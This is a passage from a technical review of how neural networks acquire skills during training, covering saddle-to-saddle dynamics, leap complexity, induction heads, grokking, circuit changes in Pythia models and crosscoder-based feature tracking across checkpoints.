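The common order in which skills appear does not explain why individual gains are abrupt. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found an explanation in a network simple enough that they could solve its training equations. The network has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so it computes $y = W_2W_1x$.

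The relationship between inputs and outputs can be split into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, which differ in many ways, while a weaker one separates dogs from cats.

For one mode, let $p$ be the strength of the connection through the first layer and $q$ the strength through the second. The network's output for that mode depends on their product, $a = pq$, and training should bring $a$ up to $s$. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(s-pq)^2$ gives

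$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q(s-pq), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p(s-pq)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, $a$ changes at a rate of $(p^2+q^2)(s-a)/\tau$. If the two layers start with equal strengths, they stay equal, so $p^2+q^2 = 2a$ and

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

When $a$ is near zero, it grows very slowly, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's tiny weight. Growth speeds up as both layers get stronger and slows down again as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

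$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

If $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at about $1.33\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $3.45\tau$. If the data contain both modes, training goes as follows:

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Strong mode (target 3) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
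|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

At time $2\tau$, the network has almost finished learning the strong mode and has barely started on the weak one. Smaller starting weights make the steps clearer. With $a_0 = 0.000001$, the half-learning times are $2.49\tau$ and $6.91\tau$, so the gap between them has doubled, but each rise takes as long as before.

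A one-layer network would instead follow $\tau\,da/dt = s-a$. It would start improving immediately and would have half learned every mode by $0.69\tau$, regardless of the mode's strength. The two-layer network learns in steps because it multiplies two small weights together, and the strengths of the modes in the data determine the order in which it learns them.

The solution assumes squared error, a very small learning rate, and inputs whose components are uncorrelated and vary equally. It also assumes small starting weights that are balanced between the layers and arranged so that the modes do not interfere with one another. When Saxe and colleagues simulated training from small random weights, without this balance or arrangement, they still got curves close to the formula. A nonlinear tanh network also behaved similarly on the same task, but they warned that this probably depends on the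 problem. Simon and colleagues compare these linear networks to the hydrogen atom in physics, which is simple enough to solve and builds intuition for harder cases.

### From saddle to saddle

In the two-mode example, the loss has almost no slope when all the weights are near zero, and again when the network has learned the strong mode but the weak one is still near zero. Both regions are near saddles, which are points where the slope is exactly zero but some directions lead downhill. Training slows near a saddle, eventually moves downhill, and may then approach another saddle. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

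*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the idea to networks built from interchangeable units, such as neurons, image filters or attention heads. The paper defines a solution as simple if a network with few units could express it, so each step should add one or a few effective units.

Their argument starts by showing that a large network contains the solutions of smaller ones. If you take the best solution for a network with one attention head and add a second head with all its weights at zero, the output doesn't change and the gradient is still zero. But the larger network can usually do better, so this point is now typically a saddle. They also show that a network can keep behaving like a smaller one as it trains. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and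 act as a single unit.

Training passes close to these saddles only if some weights grow much faster than others. In linear networks, the data cause this difference, because stronger modes grow faster. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, small differences between the heads' starting weights cause it. The equation $dv/dt = v^2$ illustrates a similar effect. If two units following it start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would have reached 0.9.

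This leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to simplified attention shortened the plateaus by bringing the largest starting values closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network, but only shortened them in attention. The dependence on starting weights may help explain why the timing of attention-based skills varies so much with the random seed, although these simulations did not involve language models.

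Steps do not always occur. Large random starting weights generally prevent them, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect them in tanh networks in general. Simplified attention can also lack successive steps if one head can express the whole solution. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses two forms of attention, one of which learns one direction at a time while the other learns everything in a single sharp drop.

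For deeper or more realistic networks, the theory is less complete. Zhang and colleagues analyse how the weights change over time only in two-layer networks, and rely on simulations and conjecture beyond that. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that deep ReLU networks favour simple directions when they leave the saddle at zero, but only suggests that they go on to visit other saddles.

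*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that an attention model with small starting weights learns in stages. In the first, the query and key weights hardly move while other weights quickly grow into a simple structure. A model in that state could not yet use attention selectively, which would fit with language models learning word frequencies before longer phrases. That link is speculative, and Barez and colleagues say researchers have not fully established how saddle-to-saddle dynamics relates to head specialisation in realistic transformers. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers the theory most directly applicable to early learning and simple settings, because many noisy changes happen at once in larger networks.

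### Parity tasks and leap complexity

In a linear network, a mode's strength determines how long the network takes to learn it. Other tasks are slow to learn because knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose a network receives many random inputs, each either +1 or −1, and has to output the product of three of them, $y = x_1x_2x_3$. This is a parity task, because the answer depends on whether the number of −1s among them is odd or even. Knowing $x_1$, or even both $x_1$ and $x_2$, doesn't help predict $y$. A network that starts with small weights therefore gets almost no useful signal about which inputs matter, and its loss can stay flat for a long time before it drops.

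The task $y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ also depends on three inputs, but the network can learn it one input at a time. It can first detect that $x_1$ predicts $y$, then use $x_1$ to find $x_2$, and then find $x_3$.

In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proposed a measure of this difference called leap complexity. A function's leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term requires when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. The staircase-like task has a leap of 1 and the three-input parity has a leap of 3. The function $y = x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 2, because its second term introduces two new inputs at once.

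They conjectured that, with $d$ independent random inputs, training time grows roughly as $d^L$ for a leap $L$ of two or more, and they proved a version of this for a limited class of functions and training procedures. With 100 inputs, going from a leap of 2 to a leap of 3 would multiply training time by about 100. The measure predicts a plateau before each difficult leap, and faster learning when simpler terms provide stepping stones.

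Leap complexity is hard to apply to language models. Words in a text are not independent random inputs, and there is no obvious way to write translation as a sum of products of inputs. A model may also reuse a relationship it learned from one task when learning another, which shortens a leap that would be long if it learned the second task alone.

### How many small steps make a smooth curve

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly, even if its individual skills appear in steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently used. Their frequencies follow a power law, with the $k$th most used quantum needed at a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$.

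Suppose that learning any quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After the model has learned the first $n$ quanta, the loss still to be removed is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, about 6% of the original removable loss remains after the model has learned 10 quanta, and 0.6% after 100. Learning the hundredth quantum removes 0.006% of the original removable loss, far too little to show as a jump in the average loss.

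Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted relationship on artificial datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort predictions into groups that might each reflect one quantum. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law that matched how loss falls as models grow, but Michaud and colleagues describe this finding as tentative. Liu and colleagues point out that the groups often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise.

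The model also treats quanta as independent additions, so it poorly describes skills that depend on earlier ones. It also fits the n-gram phases poorly, because predictions in those phases move away from the simpler statistics they matched before.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another. In the quanta model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so with $\alpha = 2$ the hundredth skill takes 100 times as long to appear as the tenth, compared with 10 times as long in the Domino model. The Domino model therefore predicts that loss improves at the same rate with training steps as with model size, whereas the quanta model predicts slower improvement with steps. According to the paper, published results seem closer to the Domino prediction, but both models wrongly imply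 that larger networks bring no power-law improvement when $\alpha = 1$.

A power law can also arise when skill frequencies don't follow one. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes learning as crossing a series of barriers of different heights. If barriers become exponentially rarer with height, and the time to cross one grows exponentially with its height, the waiting times follow a power law. A smooth power-law loss curve is therefore only weak evidence for the quanta model. A better test would be to make one skill more or less common in the training text and check whether the time at which it emerges shifts by the predicted amount.

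## Finding the components behind a new capability

If a network learns a skill in a step, some of its components must change between the checkpoint before the step and the one after it. Researchers who want to identify those components usually proceed as follows:

1. Find two neighbouring checkpoints, one without the skill and one with it.
2. Alter one component at a time, and rank the components by how much the task score changes.
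3. Alter the top-ranked components together, on new examples, and compare the effect with that of altering equally many other components in the same layers.
4. Repeat the search at other checkpoints and with other seeds.

Researchers commonly alter a component by ablation or patching. Ablation removes the information the component contributes, for instance by replacing its activity with zeros or with its average over many inputs. This shows what the model loses without the component. Patching replaces the component's activity with a copy from another input or checkpoint, which shows what that activity can cause.

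### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn these two ideas into scores. They studied subject–verb agreement: "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Call the first sentence $b$ and the second $s$. The agreement gap $G$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are", averaged over many such pairs. For a group of components $C$,

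$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C\leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G_b - G_{C\leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

Here $G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}$ is the gap on sentence $b$ when $C$'s activity is set to its average, and $G_{C\leftarrow s}$ is the gap on $b$ when $C$'s activity is copied from sentence $s$. Necessity is 100% if ablating $C$ leaves the model with no preference between the verbs. Sufficiency is 100% if patching $C$ has as much effect as swapping the whole sentence.

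In the final checkpoint of the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the gap is 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that accounts for most of this gap. They measured the circuit's necessity by ablating it, which reduces the gap by 78%, to 0.76. They measured its sufficiency by patching it, which reverses the preference and moves the gap to −2.29, 83% of the way to the −3.48 that swapping the sentence would give.

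Showing that a component is necessary for a capability can mislead, because the model may need that component for almost everything it does. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first layer's MLP at the subject, the loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82. Ablating the MLP five layers later hardly changed the loss. They took this as a sign that the first MLP may help build the representation of grammatical number, and left it out of a circuit meant to describe how that information travels to the verb.

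A component can also contribute to a capability without being necessary for it, if other components do similar work. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from "lamb" in "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the same layer began to attend from "lamb" to the adjective at about the time performance jumped. They ablated both heads at each checkpoint, either by setting the heads' query and key weights to zero or by resetting those weights to what they were at step 1.

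The researchers compared the damage with that from ablating two other heads in the layer. Ablating the chosen heads removed 21 percentage points more of the model's original score than ablating the other two when the ablation used zeros, and 33 points more when it used the old weights. In the 410-million-weight model, both differences were below one point. That model has 16 times as many heads, so the remaining ones may have compensated.

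New examples also showed that one of the two heads did something simpler than it first seemed to. Given "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". The head had been attending to whichever token came just before the noun, which in the original sentences was always the adjective.

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so head 7 in one run has no special relationship to head 7 in a run with a different seed. Researchers who repeat the search over seeds therefore have to search each run separately and compare the roles of the heads they find.

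### Induction heads

The best-known case is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers. Suppose a text contains the random tokens "blue seven oak blue". As in the example of Ada and Priya, a previous-token head records at "seven" that "blue" came before. At the second "blue", the induction head matches this record and predicts "seven". If "seven" does come next, the circuit predicts "oak". Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the model can't be relying on a common phrase it has memorised.

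A small calculation suggests why such a circuit might form abruptly. Suppose that in the finished circuit, "seven" has a score of 5 and the other three positions have scores of 0. Softmax then gives "seven" 98% of the attention. The score is proportional to the previous-token head's output multiplied by the induction head's sensitivity to it. If each is at 10% of its final strength, the score is only 0.05, and "seven" gets 26% of the attention, barely more than the 25% it would get if all four scores were equal. If each is at half strength, the score is 1.25 and "seven" gets 54%. As in the two-layer linear network, neither part is much use until the other has grown.

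Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, in which one head cannot use another's output, showed none of these changes.

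Predictions of individual words changed as expected from the circuit. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's:

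$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single layer can now match on the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. As Barez and colleagues point out, this intervenes on the circuit's formation, which ablating a head in the finished model does not. It is still imperfect evidence, since the change makes any computation that depends on the preceding token easier to learn.

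Ablations in small models without MLPs showed that nearly all of their in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence there is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. They warned that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers. They also noted that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change after the jump even if the score stays constant.

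### What induction heads need in order to form

Later experiments support the idea that the circuit needs little besides its own parts to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which make up an induction head. When the researchers trained only these three and held the other 16 fixed, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than when all 19 were trained.

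Induction heads form only if copying helps the model predict its training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that their formation depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in a text, and on how reliably the first token predicts the second when they do. They could also use the batch size and the context length (the amount of text the model sees at once) to predict when the heads would form. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore best read as a result of a particular training setup.

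Aoyama and colleagues report that model size does not affect when induction heads form, while Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned repetition tasks earlier on average. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups measured different events. An induction head can exist before its output is strong enough to make the right token the model's top prediction.

Induction heads can form abruptly without the model having just encountered some particularly helpful text, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It estimated which training samples did most to strengthen the heads and found them spread evenly over training. Samples from earlier or later in training also helped when researchers inserted them into the 100-step window in which the heads emerged, and the heads continued to develop even when researchers masked 95% of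 the samples in that window. These results are weaker evidence about how much text the circuit needs overall, because the model had already trained for about 1,400 steps.

### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning after acquiring it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task that a transformer can solve either by using a labelled example in its context or by relying partly on associations stored in its weights. The model learned the in-context strategy faster, but the other strategy eventually replaced it as training continued.

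The researchers could keep in-context learning from disappearing by changing the data so that the example in the context matched the item the model had to label. This removed the long-run advantage of the stored associations. Because a skill can appear and then disappear during training, someone trying to find out when a capability emerged could miss it by testing only the final model.

### Patching attention from a later checkpoint

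Baherwani and colleagues directly linked jumps in capability to circuits, which are often studied separately. For each skill, they took the first Pythia checkpoint that could do the task and the last one that could not. They ran both on the same prompt and copied the attention pattern of one head at a time from the later checkpoint into the earlier one.

An attention head's output is $AV$, where $A$ holds its attention weights and $V$ the value vectors it combines. The patched head computes $A_{\text{later}}V_{\text{earlier}}$. Its attention weights come from the later model, while the value vectors and everything the network computes afterwards come from the earlier model.

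Baherwani and colleagues ranked heads by how much patching each one raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that were moving attention towards the first token from every position, a common pattern called an attention sink. Patching the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more of it. In one model, repeating a string required both a previous-token head and a copying head.

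In the task with two people, one head gave substantial attention to the wrong person, "John", before the jump, but afterwards it attended mostly to the right one, "Mary".

These results show that the earlier models were close to having the skills. They could already carry the information and turn it into the right output, if something told the heads where to look. The patches leave several other possibilities open:

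- The later model's attention pattern contains the results of its earlier layers. Copying an induction head's pattern also brings in the work of the previous-token head. Learning in either head, or in both, could explain the gain.
- The test shows that the new patterns are enough to produce the skill. Copying the old patterns into the later model would test whether it depends on them.
- Choosing the 16 most helpful heads for a prompt and then testing them on that prompt favours a good result. A fairer test would use new prompts and compare the heads with 16 chosen at random.
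- Sixteen heads are 4% of those in the 410-million-weight model, but two-thirds of those in the 14-million-weight model. Recovery with 16 heads is therefore much less specific in the smallest model.

Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the same heads mattered for different copying prompts in the 410-million-weight model. On average, the top 16 heads for one prompt and the top 16 for another shared 23% of their combined heads, against about 5% expected by chance. This overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across seeds. Some heads clearly matter for the task in general, but many of the top 16 matter mainly for one prompt.

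### A task with a known attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare with. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on a task that does. The input is a string of 16 random bits, and the model has to produce another 16. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits:

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ corresponds to one output and has three ones, which mark the bits that output depends on. The matrix stays fixed throughout a run but is not given to the model.

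As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this, its loss fell in a series of sudden drops. The researchers examined one drop closely and found that two heads had together learned to attend to the correct three bits for one output. Models trained from different seeds learned the rows in different orders. The sudden drops fit the leap-complexity account of parity tasks.

Next, they biased every head towards the right bits by adding a multiple of $A$ to its attention scores before softmax. The long plateaus disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

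The number of possible patterns helps explain the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 bits, 12,870 ways to choose eight of them, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32 bits. With 32 bits, models rarely learned anything in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them.

Finding the right pattern is clearly the bottleneck in this task. A parity task is hard because the model has to find which inputs matter, and the bias supplies exactly that information, so a similar bias might help much less with a skill that is hard for other reasons. The correct pattern here also depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to attend to different positions in different texts. Baherwani and colleagues mention this limit, and add that their experiments on real language models cover only simple skills and models with fewer than 1 billion weights.

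### Stable behaviour with a changing circuit

A circuit that explains a skill when it first appears may not explain it later. Yao and colleagues tracked subject–verb agreement during one training run of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and the larger one had reached 99.0%.

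The circuit kept changing for most of the remaining training, as the table shows for the larger model. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, and the last column estimates how many neurons at the subject are needed for both to reach 50%.

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Subject neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% | 555 |
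| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

Head 7 in layer 13 contributed almost nothing when the model learned agreement, but it was by far the most important head at the end of training. Eighteen of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were still needed at the final step, although by then they worked mostly through head 7.

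The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models. Two of those six were the runs with spikes in training loss that van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers. In one of those two, the spike disrupted the circuit, but agreement accuracy held up. In all ten runs, the top three heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The number of neurons needed usually fell, but in two of the normal runs it rose again between step 18,000 and the end.

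The models' behaviour changed slightly during this time. Median accuracy in the smaller models fell from 96.9% to 91.7%, and the larger model's errors at the end came from sentences in which another noun had the opposite grammatical number. Part of the reorganisation might therefore reflect this change in behaviour. The evidence is also limited to one grammatical rule in English.

Induction heads seem to change in a similar way. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, searched for them at ten checkpoints in each of three models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE) that use about 1 billion weights per token. Of the heads that showed the induction pattern either when it first appeared or at the end, about a third showed it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely. OLMo had the same overlap, but because its first induction head kept the pattern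 and two more developed it.

A head can lose this attention pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu's ablations suggest that heads that became attention sinks stopped contributing, while heads that came to attend to earlier copies of the current token were still necessary. Tracking attention patterns alone would therefore overestimate how much of the circuit had been replaced.

Searching again for a skill's components at each checkpoint of interest helps researchers avoid misdating a circuit. If they had taken the agreement head from Pythia's final checkpoint and looked up when it became active, they would have concluded that the circuit formed long after the model had learned the skill.

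### Grokking and the trigonometric algorithm

In a few small networks, researchers know which components matter and what algorithm they carry out. The classic example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only much later starts to get unseen examples right. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits Power and colleagues with first documenting this in 2022, on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Unlike the jumps in the previous experiments, where the training loss fell suddenly, this improvement comes when the training loss has already been low for a long time.

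Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 gives 2. Memorising the answer to every training pair would not help a network with pairs it has never seen. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had grokked addition with a modulus of 113, and found that it used trigonometry.

The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$. It then combines the two inputs using standard identities:

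$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of $p$. For 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5 and $k=1$, the scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

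With a modulus of 113, one circle barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several values of $k$. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores lower on the others.

### Progress before the test score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier checkpoints. Their two progress measures were both based on the frequencies (values of $k$) that the finished network used.

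Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the network's output. It began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did, so the algorithm was developing while the network still failed on unseen pairs. Excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed. It was low while the network relied on memorisation and rose as the network came to depend on the trigonometric circuit.

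Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, memorised answers still interfered with the output on new pairs. Weight decay, a part of the training rule that steadily shrinks weights, then removed the memorised component, and test accuracy rose suddenly near the end of this gradual change.

These measures require knowing the finished algorithm and its frequencies, which vary between seeds, so they would not have warned an observer in the middle of the first such run. The agreement circuit shows that a measure built from the final components could also miss an earlier circuit that did the same job. Researchers have also tracked grokking with the local learning coefficient and with O-information, a measure of whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a group of variables. Neither requires knowing the algorithm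 beforehand.

### Why generalisation can lag behind

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation for grokking. Later in 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed that the delay comes from a transition between two ways of learning, called lazy and rich. In lazy learning, the weights move so little that the network behaves almost like a linear function of them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

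In lazy learning, the gradient at the starting weights $\theta_0$ acts as a fixed set of features. A large network can combine these features to fit the training examples, but if they suit the task badly, the network will not generalise. In rich learning, the features change during training. Grokking happens when the network first fits the training data lazily and only later learns useful features. If this account is right, starting conditions that keep a network lazy for longer should lengthen the delay before the network generalises, even without weight decay.

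*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve and also finds grokking without weight decay. One core feature determines the right answer, and the remaining inputs are a nuisance. The network learns the core feature through a product of two weights, which can be slow at first. Meanwhile, it can fit the training examples using the nuisance inputs.

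The starting weights, the strength of the core feature, regularisation and the number of examples per input dimension together determine whether grokking occurs and how long it takes. The amount of data matters most near the point where the model can only just fit every example. There, leftover nuisance features can keep test accuracy low even after the model has learned the core feature almost perfectly. Grokking can therefore be delayed because the model is slow to learn the core feature, slow to remove the nuisance features, or both.

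### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

The original definition is hard to apply to large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains that most of them see each training text about once, so they don't train repeatedly for a long time on examples they have already fitted. Their training data also mixes many subjects and contains duplicates and text that overlaps with the tests. Researchers therefore have to choose new definitions of "fitted" and "unseen".

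Using an adapted definition of grokking, Li and colleagues claimed the first evidence of it in large-scale pretraining. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes their conclusion that generalisation appears at different times in different domains, "often well after training loss has converged". Such a delay is weaker evidence than the modular-addition result, because a benchmark that needs several skills or a particular answer format can improve late even if the model never memorised a solution and then replaced it.

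*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights and tested them on five grammatical phenomena. They split the test items into two groups based on the model's exposure to the training text, one to stand in for training examples and the other for unseen examples. Accuracy became high on the first group before it did on the second.

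The paper notes that the model may have seen the relevant grammatical rule in other sentences, so the second group is not unseen in the way a withheld sum is. Familiar words could also make the first group easier from the start. To separate the two explanations, one could withhold randomly chosen word combinations from the training text while keeping each word's frequency the same.

Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking of their agreement circuit to grokking because in both, a diffuse solution gives way to a more compact one. But the models did not show the late improvement on unseen examples that defines grokking, since they already handled new sentences well at step 2,000, before most of the shrinking.

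## Following features and representation geometry across checkpoints

The searches described so far start from a particular skill. Researchers can also follow everything a layer represents, either by splitting its activity into features or by measuring how many directions the activity varies along.

### Why features are hard to match

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activity. It converts an activity vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, called a code, and then rebuilds $x$ from that code:

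$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training keeps most entries of the code $f$ at zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

If a researcher trains one autoencoder on the step-1,000 checkpoint and another on the step-2,000 checkpoint, feature 512 in the first has no special relationship to feature 512 in the second. Matching features by direction fails if the model's representation has rotated between the checkpoints. Matching them by the text that activates them is also unreliable, because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*). If a feature has no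 match at step 2,000, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same activity differently.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints together. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and records the activity $x_c$ at each token. The crosscoder combines these into one shared code, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activity separately:

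$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = \sum_i f_i\,d_i^c + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

Feature $i$ has one strength $f_i$ for each token, but a different direction $d_i^c$ at each checkpoint. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \|x_c-\hat x_c\|^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i^c\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to the length of its direction, called the decoder norm. If a feature does not improve the reconstruction at some checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. The norm therefore rises when a feature appears in the model and falls when it fades.

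For example, take a layer with only two numbers and three checkpoints. On the token "Priya", a feature for that exact token has strength 1 and a feature for people's names has strength 2:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for the token "Priya" | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Its norm | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Direction for people's names | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.5) |
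| Its norm | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilt activity | (1, 0) | (1.6, 1.6) | (0, 3) |

The token feature fades while the name feature grows and rotates. Only the shape of each norm curve is meaningful, because doubling a feature's strength and halving the lengths of all its direction vectors would leave both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether the norm tracks a feature's presence. At each checkpoint, they trained linear classifiers to predict from the model's activity whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error correlated with the norm at −0.87 on average, so features with low norms were usually hard to read from the activity. This supports the norm as a measure of presence, but a model may carry a feature without using it.

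### Features that form early and late

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer from 32 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed before training, weakened around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. An untrained network can have features because random weights still give different tokens different vectors.

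Around step 1,000, most features also shifted to a direction nearly perpendicular to their old one. Matching separate dictionaries by direction would therefore have found few matches between checkpoints before and after that step. Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Some rose to their peak abruptly and others gradually.

The turning point was similar in two other seeds of the small Pythia model and in a GPT-2 model. Its timing is approximate because Pythia has few checkpoints from that period.

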